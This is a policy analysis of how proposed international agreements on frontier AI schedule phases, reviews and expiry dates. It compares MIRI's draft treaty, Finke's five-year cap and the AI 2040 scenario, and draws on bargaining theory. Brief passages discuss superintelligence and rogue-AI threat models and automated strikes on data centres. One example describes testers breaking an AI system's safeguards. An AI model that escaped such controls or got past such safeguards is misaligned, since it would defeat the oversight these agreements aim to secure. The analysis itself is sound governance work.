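# Fixed Dates and Scheduled Review Conferences in Roadmaps for International AI Cooperation

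## How a date can move an international agreement forward

A phased agreement is an international agreement whose obligations come into force in stages, usually with the lighter ones first. Plans for international cooperation on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are often phased. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), for example, lays out a path to an international AI agency that begins with tests of "frontier" models (the most capable of their time), goes on to agreed safeguards, and ends with trial inspections of data centres.

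A trigger is whatever moves the parties from one phase of an agreement to the next. A calendar trigger is a date or a fixed interval. A condition trigger is a fact that someone has to establish, such as the result of an inspection or the measured ability of an AI model. A hybrid trigger combines the two, for instance by starting the next phase on a set date or after a verified finding, whichever comes first. People who design AI agreements disagree about how much to rely on calendar triggers, because nobody can say at signing how far AI will have advanced by a given date.

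### Why distrustful states take small steps

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) used an example of two donors to show why dividing an agreement into phases can help. Each donor promises to give the Red Cross a million dollars if the other does the same. Whoever pays second is tempted to keep the money, and because each foresees this, neither pays. If they split the million into many small payments and take turns, neither ever risks more than one small payment, and each has a reason to continue.

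The political scientist Andrew Kydd turned a similar idea into a formal game, which *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) tested on human players. Two players choose whether to cooperate or defect in each of two rounds, whose stakes are set separately. Neither knows whether the other is benign or hostile. A benign player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it exploits a cooperative partner, while a hostile player gets 1 and 2 respectively. A player of either type loses 1 if it cooperates alone, and both get 0 if both defect. In a single round where benign players cooperate and hostile ones defect, a benign player should cooperate only if it thinks its partner is at least 50% likely to be benign.

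A first round can raise that confidence if its stakes are moderate. If cheating would gain almost nothing, a hostile player will also cooperate to hide its intentions, and if the stakes are too high, a benign player will not take the risk. In the laboratory, moderate stakes worked best, as Kydd predicted, but players cooperated less often than the theory implies, and low initial trust held them back. A hotline is an example of a first phase whose stakes may be too low. A hostile government gives up very little by answering it, so its rival learns very little from a year of answered calls, but a fixed date would still move both governments to the next phase.

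Phases also leave time to develop and install verification tools. States that distrust each other will want to check each other's compliance with limits on AI training, and many of the tools for doing so do not exist yet. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) warn that testing and installing them will take substantial time, and that some of the work must happen in sequence, so spending more cannot make up for a late start. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests building and piloting the tools first, then having expert attackers try to break them, and then manufacturing and adopting them. Most of the problems it lists had received little or no work as of early 2025.

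### Four jobs for a calendar

Dates can do four different things in an agreement:

- They can set a deadline for an obligation. The Chemical Weapons Convention gave its parties dates by which to destroy their stockpiles.
- They can start the next phase automatically, with no further decision by anyone.
- They can convene a review. At a review conference a treaty's parties meet, at set intervals, to judge how the treaty is working; those of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty do so every five years. A stocktake, the term in the Paris climate agreement, is a scheduled assessment of the parties' collective progress towards a shared goal.
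- They can end things. An expiry date is the day on which an agreement, or a limit in it, lapses unless the parties renew it.

Any calendar clause has to settle who makes the decision when the date arrives and what happens if they cannot agree. This fallback rule can matter more than the date. Suppose a limit on AI training comes up for renewal after five years and renewal needs every state's consent. If the limit lapses without agreement, a state that dislikes it can end it by withholding consent. If the limit continues by default, failure to agree favours the states that want to keep it.

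The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers uses most of these devices. Under its implementation plan, *Annex V*, the deal was to take effect 90 days after the UN Security Council endorsed it, unless all participants agreed on an earlier day. The main sanctions relief would begin only once the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had verified that Iran had carried out a list of measures. Further relief was due after eight years or when the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in Iran remained in peaceful use, whichever came first. The Security Council's remaining measures would expire after ten years, unless the older sanctions had been reinstated by then.

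The early steps went to plan. The Council of the EU, in *Iran's nuclear agreement*, dates the start to 18 October 2015, 90 days after the endorsement, and the verified sanctions relief to 16 January 2016. The United States left the deal in 2018. The eight-year date, in October 2023, should have given Iran certainty, since relief would come even if the IAEA never reached its conclusion. But lifting the sanctions required a decision by ministers, and the EU kept them in place, citing Iran's non-compliance. The UN sanctions returned in September 2025, twenty days before the expiry date.

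Conditions can also fail, though less visibly than dates. South Korea and the United States have tried both in deciding when Seoul should take over wartime command of its own forces from an American general. They first scheduled the transfer for 2012. In 2010, after a North Korean nuclear test and the sinking of a South Korean warship, they postponed it to December 2015, according to Crisis Group's *U.S.-ROK Alliance Management* (2014). In October 2014 they made the transfer depend instead on South Korea acquiring certain defensive capabilities, and the Pentagon's *U.S., South Korea reach agreement for wartime control of forces* stated that there would be no new date.

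Twelve years later, there is still no target year for the OPCON transfer (Bahk, 2026, *Seoul expects substantive progress on OPCON transfer at early 2027 defense talks*). In October 2026 the American commander in Korea said that "conditions have changed", pointed to North Korea's recent missile launches, and indicated that the transfer needed new standards. Seoul's defence ministry replied that the goal might never be reached if the standards kept changing (The Korea Herald, 2026, *Pentagon reaffirms conditions-based OPCON transition to S. Korea amid debate over timing*). The annual ministerial meeting at which Seoul had hoped to advance the transfer also moved from October to early 2027 (Bahk, 2026, *Korea-US annual security meeting pushed to early 2027*).

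Both dates failed too, each time because of a growing threat from the North, so we can't simply blame the conditions. But the governments had to postpone a published date publicly in 2010, which they have not had to do since 2014 because there has been no date.

### An invented pact, run twice

Suppose two rival states sign an AI pact with three phases. In phase one, they run a hotline for AI incidents. In phase two, they share data on their large training runs. In phase three, they cap training compute, the amount of calculation used to train an AI model, and let inspectors check that both sides stay under the cap.

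The drafters expect to have inspection tools that both sides trust by month 24. They expect AI to reach a level they consider dangerous by month 30, and they define that level as a time horizon of one working year. (A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in the working time of a skilled human, that it completes half the time.)

If the pact runs on dates, phase two starts in month 12 and phase three in month 24, whatever has happened by then. If it runs on conditions, phase two starts when the hotline has passed a set of joint drills, and phase three starts when a joint panel certifies the inspection tools.

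| What happens | Run on dates | Run on conditions |
|---|---|---|
| All goes as expected | Cap starts in month 24, with inspections | The same |
| Inspection tools come a year late | Cap starts in month 24; nobody can check it until month 36 | Cap starts in month 36, six months after the danger level |
| AI advances a year early | Cap starts in month 24, six months after the danger level | The same |

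If the verification tools are late, the dated pact's cap still binds in month 24, but inspectors have no means of checking it. A state that keeps to the cap cannot prove it, because a state that breaks the cap can file an identical declaration. If both states file on time but one continues training as before, the result is hollow compliance, in which a party meets the date without making the change in conduct that the date was meant to bring about. Postponing phase three would be more honest, but it would show everyone that the pact's dates can move. An unchecked cap still has some value, because intelligence services may notice a very large data centre, and a government already restraining its own companies has a strong reason to fund the missing tools.

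Under the conditional pact, no state has an obligation that cannot be verified. But a state that does not want a cap can find fault with each version of the verification tools, and it loses nothing by delaying. Its engineers may even be right about the faults. The delay could last more than a year.

Both versions work less well if dangerous AI arrives early. In month 18, each government can see in the shared data that the other has trained a model past the danger level, but the pact requires neither to stop. The condition doesn't help because it depends on inspection tools. The drafters could have tied it to AI instead, so that the cap starts as soon as any model reaches the danger level. The cap would then start in month 18, six months before inspection was possible and after the first dangerous model had been trained.

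The level of the cap may also be wrong by then. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that better algorithms and data steadily raise what a model can do for a given amount of training compute. If those improvements are why AI arrived early, a cap chosen at the signing will be too high and will also take effect too late.

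Combining a date with a condition can fix one problem at a time. If a cap takes effect at month 24 or when a model reaches the danger level, whichever comes first, it protects against fast AI progress but leaves a period without inspections. If it takes effect at month 24 or when the inspection tools are certified, whichever comes later, it avoids imposing a limit nobody can verify, but the wait could be indefinite. To soften that wait, a looser cap with declarations and site visits could apply if the panel has not certified the tools by month 24, and stay in place until it does. Someone would still need the authority to decide whether a model has reached the danger level or a tool works.

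### The dispute over dates

Those who favour dates point out that officials pay attention to deadlines. A minister with a conference coming up has to arrive with a position, and a government that wants to delay has to ask for the delay openly. They add that a date is easy to verify. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, graded several ways of deciding when to relax a limit on AI, and a fixed time limit scored high on both verifiability and precedent in earlier treaties. Finke also sees it as a possible stopgap while the parties work out something better.

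In the same grading, a fixed time limit scores low on accuracy, meaning how well it tracks whether the risk has gone down. This is the main objection to dates. AI may become dangerous sooner than expected when the limit was set, or safe methods may arrive later. Finke argues that developers who are confident a limit will lapse can spend the last months preparing for a sprint. Because the date is known, everyone with an interest in the renewal also knows when to lobby. Critics add that governments can meet a deadline simply by producing documents.

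The ease of verifying a date deserves less weight than it usually gets, because confirming that a state did what was due on that date is as hard as ever. Schelling observed that parties often have to write a bargain in terms of something they can observe, even when it is not what they care about, as when a firm pays a salesman by sales rather than effort. A date is an extreme case because it is perfectly observable but linked to risk only by someone's forecast.

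Conditions, like dates, are proxies for risk. Finke notes that if a limit depended on the number of AI incidents, someone who wanted to keep the limit could stage incidents. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports a similar worry about thresholds based on a model's expected abilities, because those abilities are hard to predict and the thresholds may be hard to enforce.

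AI companies already use condition triggers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "if-then commitments", under which a developer adds safeguards if a model is found to have a specified dangerous ability, such as giving novices real help in making a biological weapon. During 2025, some developers announced that they could not rule out that further testing would show a model had such an ability. A company can choose to be cautious in that case, but two rival governments would need a rule for whether that uncertainty is enough to start the next phase.

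Experience with AI cannot settle the dispute yet, because no binding international limit on frontier AI has been in force long enough to test either view. Scher and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that the political will for their own proposal did not exist, and Finke in 2026 still described efforts towards an agreement as at a very early stage. The evidence is therefore indirect. Draft agreements show what their designers would schedule. Bargaining theory and laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of a deadline, though the experiments use volunteers in place of governments. The nuclear, climate and chemical weapons treaties provide decades of kept and missed dates, though on problems that mostly change more slowly than AI. Since 2023, participants in AI diplomacy have also set dates, some of which have already passed, and measurements of AI progress indicate how much can change between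 scheduled meetings.

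## What draft AI agreements and roadmaps put on a calendar

Draft AI agreements often set dates for routine duties, such as declaring chips or letting inspectors in, but rarely for moving from one phase to the next. The fullest draft comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task.

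Under the draft agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations of a computer. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The ban would have covered some strong models of 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

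### A three-year review and a thirty-day emergency power

Article XIV of the MIRI draft provides for a review conference every three years after the agreement enters into force. Scher and colleagues took the idea from the conferences held every five years under the nuclear and biological weapons treaties. They shortened the interval because AI is prone to rapid shifts, but say three years may still be too long.

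Only an Executive Council, not the conference, can amend the agreement. The Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and both must agree to any amendment. Other states may attend the conference and submit recommendations, which the Council is free to ignore.

A fixed cap on training compute becomes less restrictive over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a model trained at the cap three years after signing could match one that would have needed 27 times as much compute at signing. Their draft agreement bans much of the research behind this trend, which should slow it, though they expect some progress to continue.

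The draft agreement therefore provides a faster way to change the limits. A Coalition Technical Body, run by a Director-General, can test models trained within the rules and propose new thresholds at any time. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of banned research. The change lasts thirty days and then needs the Executive Council's approval.

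This is a hybrid trigger in which a finding starts the change and a date can end it. Suppose tests in March show that models trained just under the cap can now do much of the work of AI research, and the Director-General cuts the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP that week. If both governments approve within thirty days, the lower cap stays. Otherwise, even if they are still negotiating, the old cap returns in April, although the models are as capable as they were in March. Each government also has a general veto over the technical body's decisions, and it is unclear whether one could use it to block the change before the thirty days are up.

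The fallback rule favours the looser limit here. The opposite rule would keep an emergency cut in place until both governments agreed to lift it. That would protect better against fast progress, but an appointed official could then shut down part of both countries' AI industries indefinitely with the support of only one government, and I doubt that either would sign. As Scher and colleagues point out, requiring consensus also has a benefit, because neither government can relax the limits alone under short-term pressure.

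The draft also sets deadlines in days and hours. Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each party must find every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), move it to a declared site and register it. The party must then update the register at least every 90 days. Once the Council calls for an inspection of a suspect site, the state has 24 hours to admit inspectors. A state has 36 hours to acknowledge a concern raised by another party and five days to explain itself, half of what the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. These deadlines are short because a hidden training run could do its damage within weeks. Inspectors can check on the spot whether most of them have been met.

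The agreement has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues want the limits to last until the danger has passed, and they suggest signs of that: a field of safety research with years of success, expert consensus that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global monitoring. They think a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. A state may leave on twelve months' notice, during which it must hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable.

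MIRI's route from today's world to this agreement has six stages:

1. The two governments issue a joint declaration and begin research on verification.
2. They open secure channels, warn each other of major training runs and exchange confidential disclosures every year.
3. They negotiate the limits and test the means of checking them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Governments and researchers use the time to solve the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
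6. They build it safely.

Apart from the yearly disclosures in stage two, the sequence has no dates. Scher and colleagues call it hypothetical and expect governments to take the more demanding steps as political will increases. That condition has no deadline and an inspector couldn't verify it, so a government that preferred to remain at stage two could do so for years without breaking a promise. Scher and colleagues warn against delay because chips spread and become harder to track. A target date for finishing the tests in stage three couldn't make the tools work, but it would at least oblige the two governments to explain a delay.

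### Finke's five-year term

Finke assumes a similar cap on training compute and asks how it should end. Finke grades each possible trigger for relaxing the cap on four criteria: accuracy, verifiability, precedent in earlier treaties, and preservation of sovereignty. An accurate trigger tracks the risk even when companies or governments try to game it. Preservation of sovereignty is how much freedom a state keeps to leave if it changes its mind about AI.

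| Way of relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No harmful incidents involving AI | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| One AI project shared by all countries | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| A state's withdrawal in exceptional circumstances | Low | High | Low | Medium |
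| Conditions to be written later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |
| No rule for relaxing it | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Finke recommends a fixed term of five years, even though a fixed time limit should do badly on Finke's own ranking of criteria. Accuracy ranks as the most important, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. A fixed limit fails on accuracy and does best on verifiability and precedent. Progress in preparedness, meaning safety research plus society's ability to cope with advanced AI, should do best overall.

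This is because nobody knows how to write preparedness into a treaty. The parties could ask a council of experts to estimate the chance of catastrophe, but a government worried mainly about unemployment may reject the judgement of a council worried mainly about rogue AI. They could instead set a concrete test, but one of Finke's examples shows that such a test can mislead. Paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful content, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relaxed its cap after the first result would have relied on a safeguard that soon failed.

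Finke's term is meant to give the parties time to write better exit conditions. At the start they set up an organisation to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society, which the parties then have to accept. Finke borrows this structure from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose parties committed to research and agreed binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. AI moves much faster than ozone loss, so in Finke's version the limits apply from the first day and only the exit conditions come later.

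I think this is a sensible use of a date, because it only sets a deadline for a negotiation and doesn't require anyone to forecast when AI will be safe. The plan is weakest if the negotiation fails. If the parties haven't agreed on conditions after five years, they may agree to extend the deal by another two years or to end it, but an extension needs agreement from the same governments that have just failed to agree. Finke does not say what happens if some want to extend and others refuse. Since the agreement is supposed to end after five years, the natural reading is that the cap lapses.

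A government that wants the cap gone could therefore block the conditions in year four and the extension in year five. As a partial remedy, Finke proposes naming in advance a smaller group of signatories whose agreement is enough. That would stop a minor party from holding up the others, but it wouldn't help if the United States or China refused, since neither would join a treaty that let the rest overrule it.

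The two drafts also differ on how quickly a state may leave. Finke proposes four months' notice, assuming that a country outside the treaty might start building a data centre large enough to catch up with the members. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member could leave in time to stay ahead. Scher and colleagues ask for twelve months so that the remaining parties have time to remove the leaver's chips. A long notice period makes sense only if the members can stop outsiders from catching up in the meantime.

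Finke's high grade for precedent seems generous to me, because fixed terms have a mixed record even among the treaties in the paper's appendix. The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) made it permanent after its first 25 years. But the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, ended after Japan gave notice, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, has expired. None of the treaties Finke surveyed specifies conditions that would end it entirely, so there is little precedent for that approach either.

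Some of the appendix's dates are also wrong. Finke gives the Washington treaty a minimum term of about 14 years and says Japan gave notice after 24. Japan gave notice in December 1934, twelve years after the signing. The NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal, not six, as Finke writes. Finke also writes that New START's parties renewed it a month before it was due to expire, but the extension took effect only two days before. None of these errors would change a grade, though the last one makes the renewal look less rushed than it was.

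### Who raises the ceiling in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026, has a much longer timetable. It presents its recommendation, called Plan A, as a story. In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action, but a deal between the United States and China delays it until 2040.

Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for Plan A, summarises its phases in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the late 2020s, the two governments agree to locate nearly all AI chips and move them to data centres that both can audit. From the early 2030s, they allow more capable AI up to a ceiling, which they raise together, at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, they stop at roughly the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people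 intend. Around 2040, they hand some powers of government, such as control of nuclear weapons, to AI systems they have come to trust, and superintelligence follows.

These years are forecasts of how long each step would take. Alexander's account suggests that the two governments would decide when to move by judging whether it was safe. They go "as fast as possible without compromising on safety" and hand over power once they are very certain that the AI is aligned, which the forecasters guess might be in 2040. After the handover, Alexander would let the trusted systems take until 2100 if they thought superintelligence needed that long.

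It is much less clear whose judgement counts. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI models to keep learning while in use. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but US regulators want a ban. The US regulators judge a model's safety by studying it before release, and a model that keeps learning could gain new abilities afterwards. The two presidents argue and threaten each other by phone until China agrees to a ban that applies to both countries.

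*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes this episode and objects that the plan is only half a deal. The plan describes in detail how each country can watch and, if necessary, destroy the other's computing power, but it has no procedure for deciding what either may do with that power. The critique argues that governments usually sign treaties to narrow what they have to fight over, and would hesitate to sign one that leaves so much to threats. One of the scenario's writers replied that the team had debated how much structure to add, that even this loose arrangement would improve on the present, and that they would welcome a better design.

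I agree with the critic that this is a serious gap, and it affects the timetable as well as the politics. If the two governments cannot agree to raise the ceiling, it presumably stays where it is. But if they cannot agree to ban a new training method, the company that discovered it presumably goes ahead. A deadlock between the presidents would therefore slow AI down in the first case and speed it up in the second. Even a simple rule, such as requiring both regulators' consent for any new method, would settle this before the first dispute.

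### Why the forecasters would not wait longer

If safety findings decide the pace, the two governments could in principle wait for as long as the findings take. The AI Futures Project doesn't want them to wait indefinitely, and Astral Codex Ten gives three main reasons:

- Deals decay. American and Russian arms treaties held for decades before they broke down, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted only a few years before the United States left.
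- Some chips will stay hidden. The forecasters estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving. Eventually a university-sized computer could train a dangerous model, and no inspector could find every machine of that size.

Together, these reasons suggest finishing within a decade or two. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project describes a transition lasting "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". The first two reasons are also arguments against a permanent halt. *A short summary of ai 2040 plan a* predicts that such a halt would fall apart within years or decades, perhaps leaving the world worse off than before, and that the risk from secret projects would grow the longer it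 lasted.

The argument from decay seems the weakest of the three to me. How long a treaty lasts depends partly on its terms, and New START ended on the expiry date set in its text. Permanent treaties can end too, as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did after the United States withdrew in 2002. But an AI deal that made a departing state give up its chips, as MIRI's would, might last longer than either. The argument from hidden chips is stronger because it doesn't depend on the political mood, although it rests on an estimate of 1.5% that nobody can test before inspections begin.

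The forecasters are less certain about this than their timetable suggests. Their scenario includes a much longer halt, Plan S, as an alternative, and one author wrote in reply to a reader that it "might even be better than Plan A". They don't propose writing 2040 into a treaty, which would be unwise when they can't rule out a wait of several decades.

### The chips that pile up in the meantime

Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, describe the cautious decade as a way of "keeping the whole thing reversible". In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the research group Forethought doubts that it would be reversible. Under the plan, the two governments hold back software improvements from about 2030 but keep building data centres, because they expect larger models with readable reasoning to be easier to supervise than smaller, cleverer ones.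 If the deal then collapses, all that computing power is available for a race.

Forethought works out the danger from the AI Futures Project's own figures. Total computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and the start of 2033, and about a hundredfold again by 2040. Each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors, about five times faster. An explosion would therefore run 25 (5²) times faster in 2033 than in 2030, and roughly 600 (5⁴) times faster in 2040. One that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

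How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the deal. Forethought grants that if an intelligence explosion is coming anyway and will almost certainly kill everyone, speeding it up changes little. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented one, the plan could create the danger it was meant to avoid.

The AI Futures Project proposes what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States and China would place their data centres within each other's reach, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The chips would stop working unless the rival kept sending them encrypted permission, so a country that cheated would lose its computing power.

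Forethought raises several doubts about this. Detecting a breach might take days, by which time the explosion could be over. The threat may also be hard to believe. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops a country from striking first. Here, a country that caught its rival cheating would have to strike first, knowing it would lose its own data centres in return. To stop the cheater from rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy. Forethought suggests one fix, which is to let AI systems bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. That would be a condition trigger with no human decision involved, and a false alarm would be catastrophic.

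Forethought leans towards the opposite approach, at least at first, in which chip production stops and AI improves slowly through better software. A government that regrets this can build more data centres later, which is easier than persuading its citizens to tear down a decade of construction. Forethought remains broadly sympathetic to Plan A and isn't sure which approach is safer overall, because new software can leak to secret projects more easily than chips can.

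The objection also applies to other drafts. A cap on the size of training runs, such as Finke's, does not by itself stop anyone from buying chips. If Finke's cap lapsed after five or seven years, companies could train their largest models yet on equipment they had bought for other purposes. Scher and colleagues would monitor chips rather than destroy them, and they admit that a country breaking the agreement might therefore move quickly. They estimate that rebuilding could take a decade or more if governments dismantled the chips and the factories. Anyone who puts an expiry date on a limit should therefore decide what happens to the hardware before that date.

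### The drafts side by side

Several other proposals rely less on fixed dates. *A Narrow Path*, a plan published in 2024, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. This is a target for how long its measures should hold, so it is closer to MIRI's decades than to Finke's five-year term. Scholefield, Martin and Barten propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which findings of unacceptable risk would trigger a pause regardless of the date. The 2025 roadmap towards an international AI agency ties its phases to the series of AI summits. Governments would not have to create a new set of meetings, but a host who cares more about investment than safety could leave a phase without a meeting to launch it.

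The three proposals with the most detail compare as follows.

| Proposal | Date or interval | What happens | Who decides | If they cannot agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, review conference | Every three years | Parties assess the agreement | United States and China, by consensus | The text stays as it is |
| Scher and colleagues, emergency change | After 30 days | A new limit needs approval to continue | The same two governments | The old limit returns |
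| Scher and colleagues, six stages | None | Governments take on heavier commitments | The governments taking part | They remain at the current stage |
| Finke | Year five, with a possible extension to year seven | Parties adopt exit conditions, extend the cap or end it | All parties, or a group named in advance | The cap appears to lapse |
| AI Futures Project | Early 2030s to about 2040 | The ceiling rises, then stops, then AI takes on some powers of government | United States and China, by bargaining | No rule short of destroying data centres |

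None of the dates in the table automatically tightens a limit. The three-year conference can end without changing anything, and the rules loosen at the other two deadlines, thirty days and five years, if nobody acts. A government that wants lasting tighter limits needs its rival's consent each time.

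## What bargaining theory and laboratory experiments say about deadlines and reviews

Finke proposes an AI agreement that runs for five years, and Scher and colleagues propose one that is reviewed every three years. Neither number comes from a theory, although economists and political scientists have long studied the best length for an agreement. They have also run experiments on how deadlines affect negotiators and whether scheduled reviews change people's behavior.

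### Why states sign for a fixed term

States often expect to benefit from cooperation without knowing which of them will gain most. Barbara Koremenos formally modeled this problem in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001). In her model, two states choose between a permanent agreement and a fixed-term one, which they renegotiate when it ends and then make permanent. They learn what the agreement is worth to each of them only through experience with it.

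A fixed term can be attractive because it narrows the range of outcomes a state faces. Suppose, for illustration, that a treaty between two states produces 20 units of benefit a year, and that one state will get 16 and the other 4, with even odds of which gets more. Under a permanent treaty, a state ends up with either 32 or 8 over two years. If the two renegotiate after the first year and split the second year's benefit equally, it ends up with 26 or 14, minus the cost of the talks. The average is the same before that cost, but a cautious government will accept a somewhat lower average in return for a narrower range. The unlucky state also has less reason to break the treaty. Koremenos argues that states break few agreements partly because they choose the duration with this danger in mind.

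A fixed term is more valuable when the parties are less certain how the gains will be divided, and less valuable when there is more "noise", meaning changes in outcomes that the agreement did not cause. Suppose AI incidents fall by a third in the year after a cap on training compute takes effect. The cap may be responsible, or companies may have improved their safeguards anyway. If the parties can't tell which, they will renegotiate knowing little more than when they signed. An AI agreement would probably have both high uncertainty and high noise, so a short term isn't automatically better under the model.

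Koremenos applied the model to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose parties agreed to an initial term of 25 years with regular reviews. They did not know how the treaty would affect their security, their access to civilian nuclear technology or European integration. Over time it became clear that the treaty would not obstruct integration, and other doubts lessened too.

Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, tested the theory more broadly, on a random sample of agreements from the four main areas of international relations. Fixed terms were more common where uncertainty and risk aversion were greater, and less common where they were more burdensome. Haftel and Thompson (2018), in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?*, studied treaties that protect foreign investors. They argue that states renegotiate when they learn something new about the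 legal and political consequences of what they signed. They can learn this from an arbitration case, which may arise years before or after a scheduled review.

Koremenos's model assumes that when the parties renegotiate, they use what they have learned but their bargaining power stays the same. The assumption of constant bargaining power fits AI badly, because an AI agreement would probably last through large changes in power. A government that expects to be stronger in three years will want to reopen the terms then, while one that expects to be weaker will want them fixed now.

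A fixed term can still help states agree when some want lasting commitments and others want flexibility, as it did in the International Coffee Agreement of 1962. Brazil and Colombia wanted export quotas that locked in their dominance, while many African countries, whose production was growing, wanted quotas that could change. A limited term with renegotiation let both groups sign.

### How often to reopen the terms

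The best interval between renegotiations depends on how quickly the terms go out of date and how burdensome each round of talks is. As an illustration devised for this report, suppose that t years after the last renegotiation, outdated terms cause the parties losses of c × t per year, so the yearly loss grows steadily until they update the terms. Each renegotiation imposes a burden of k, which covers officials' time, political risk and money.

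If the parties renegotiate every T years, outdated terms cost them cT²/2 over each interval. Adding k and dividing by T gives the average cost per year:

cT/2 + k/T

A longer interval raises the cost of outdated terms and lowers the cost of talks. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens when

T = √(2k/c)

If k = 8, the best interval is four years for a slow technology (c = 1) and one year for a fast one (c = 16).

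| Years between renegotiations | Yearly cost, slow technology | Yearly cost, fast technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 | 16 |
| 2 | 5 | 20 |
| 4 | 4 | 34 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 41.6 |
| 8 | 5 | 65 |

Because of the square root, a technology that makes terms outdated 16 times as fast needs talks only four times as often. Small errors in the interval also add little to the parties' total burden. For the slow technology, a five-year interval is barely worse than the best one. But keeping a four-year cycle for the fast technology creates more than twice the burden of yearly talks.

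The formula also gives a rough way to judge the three-year interval in the MIRI draft. If five years is the right interval for the nuclear and biological weapons treaties, and talks cost the same, then three years is right for AI if it makes its treaty outdated about 2.8 times as fast, since (5/3)² is roughly 2.8. The real ratio is probably higher, because better algorithms quickly weaken a fixed cap on training compute.

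The illustration leaves out several things that matter for AI:

- Losses may not grow steadily. If a model crosses a dangerous threshold, most of the damage could come at once, and no regular interval deals with that well.
- Talks can fail. The formula assumes that every renegotiation succeeds and brings the terms fully up to date.
- The cost of talks may depend on how often they happen. Rivals who meet every year may become quicker at it, or they may reopen every old quarrel.
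- Governments change their behaviour when they know that talks are coming.

Harris and Holmström showed in 1987 that the best contract lasts for less time when uncertainty is greater and for longer when rewriting it costs more (Harstad 2024, *On International Cooperation*). Bård Harstad, an economist at Stanford, has spent much of the past two decades studying what happens before negotiations begin.

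### Why upcoming talks can discourage investment

In Harstad's climate models, countries can agree to limit emissions, but each decides how much to invest in clean technology, because outsiders cannot easily verify such investment. A country that has already built wind farms can cut emissions cheaply, so the others ask it to cut more, while one that has built none can say that cuts would be expensive and ask for a larger allowance. In 2008, the New York Times reported that leaders seeking concessions said countries like Denmark had a built-in advantage because they already relied more on renewable energy.

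Economists call this a hold-up problem. Each government can foresee that its investment will weaken its bargaining position, so it invests less as talks approach. It also expects the coming treaty to reduce everyone's emissions, which makes its own contribution seem less urgent. Together, these effects can make governments invest less than they would if they expected no treaty. Harstad finds that a series of short agreements can leave every country worse off than no agreement. This is more likely when there are many countries and when clean technology is expensive and long-lasting.

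*Climate Contracts* (Harstad 2012) finds that countries invest too little in clean power when a climate agreement is short or close to its expiry date. The remedy is to set stricter emission limits in those cases, because a country that is allowed to emit less has a stronger reason to build clean power.

A permanent agreement with fixed limits would avoid the hold-up problem, but nobody knows what the right limit will be in fifty years. In Harstad's model, the best length for an agreement balances these two concerns. In one version of the model, random shocks change the amount of greenhouse gas in the atmosphere, and an end date is worthwhile only if the variance of those shocks exceeds a threshold. The threshold is proportional to the square of the cost of clean technology, so doubling the cost quadruples the threshold.

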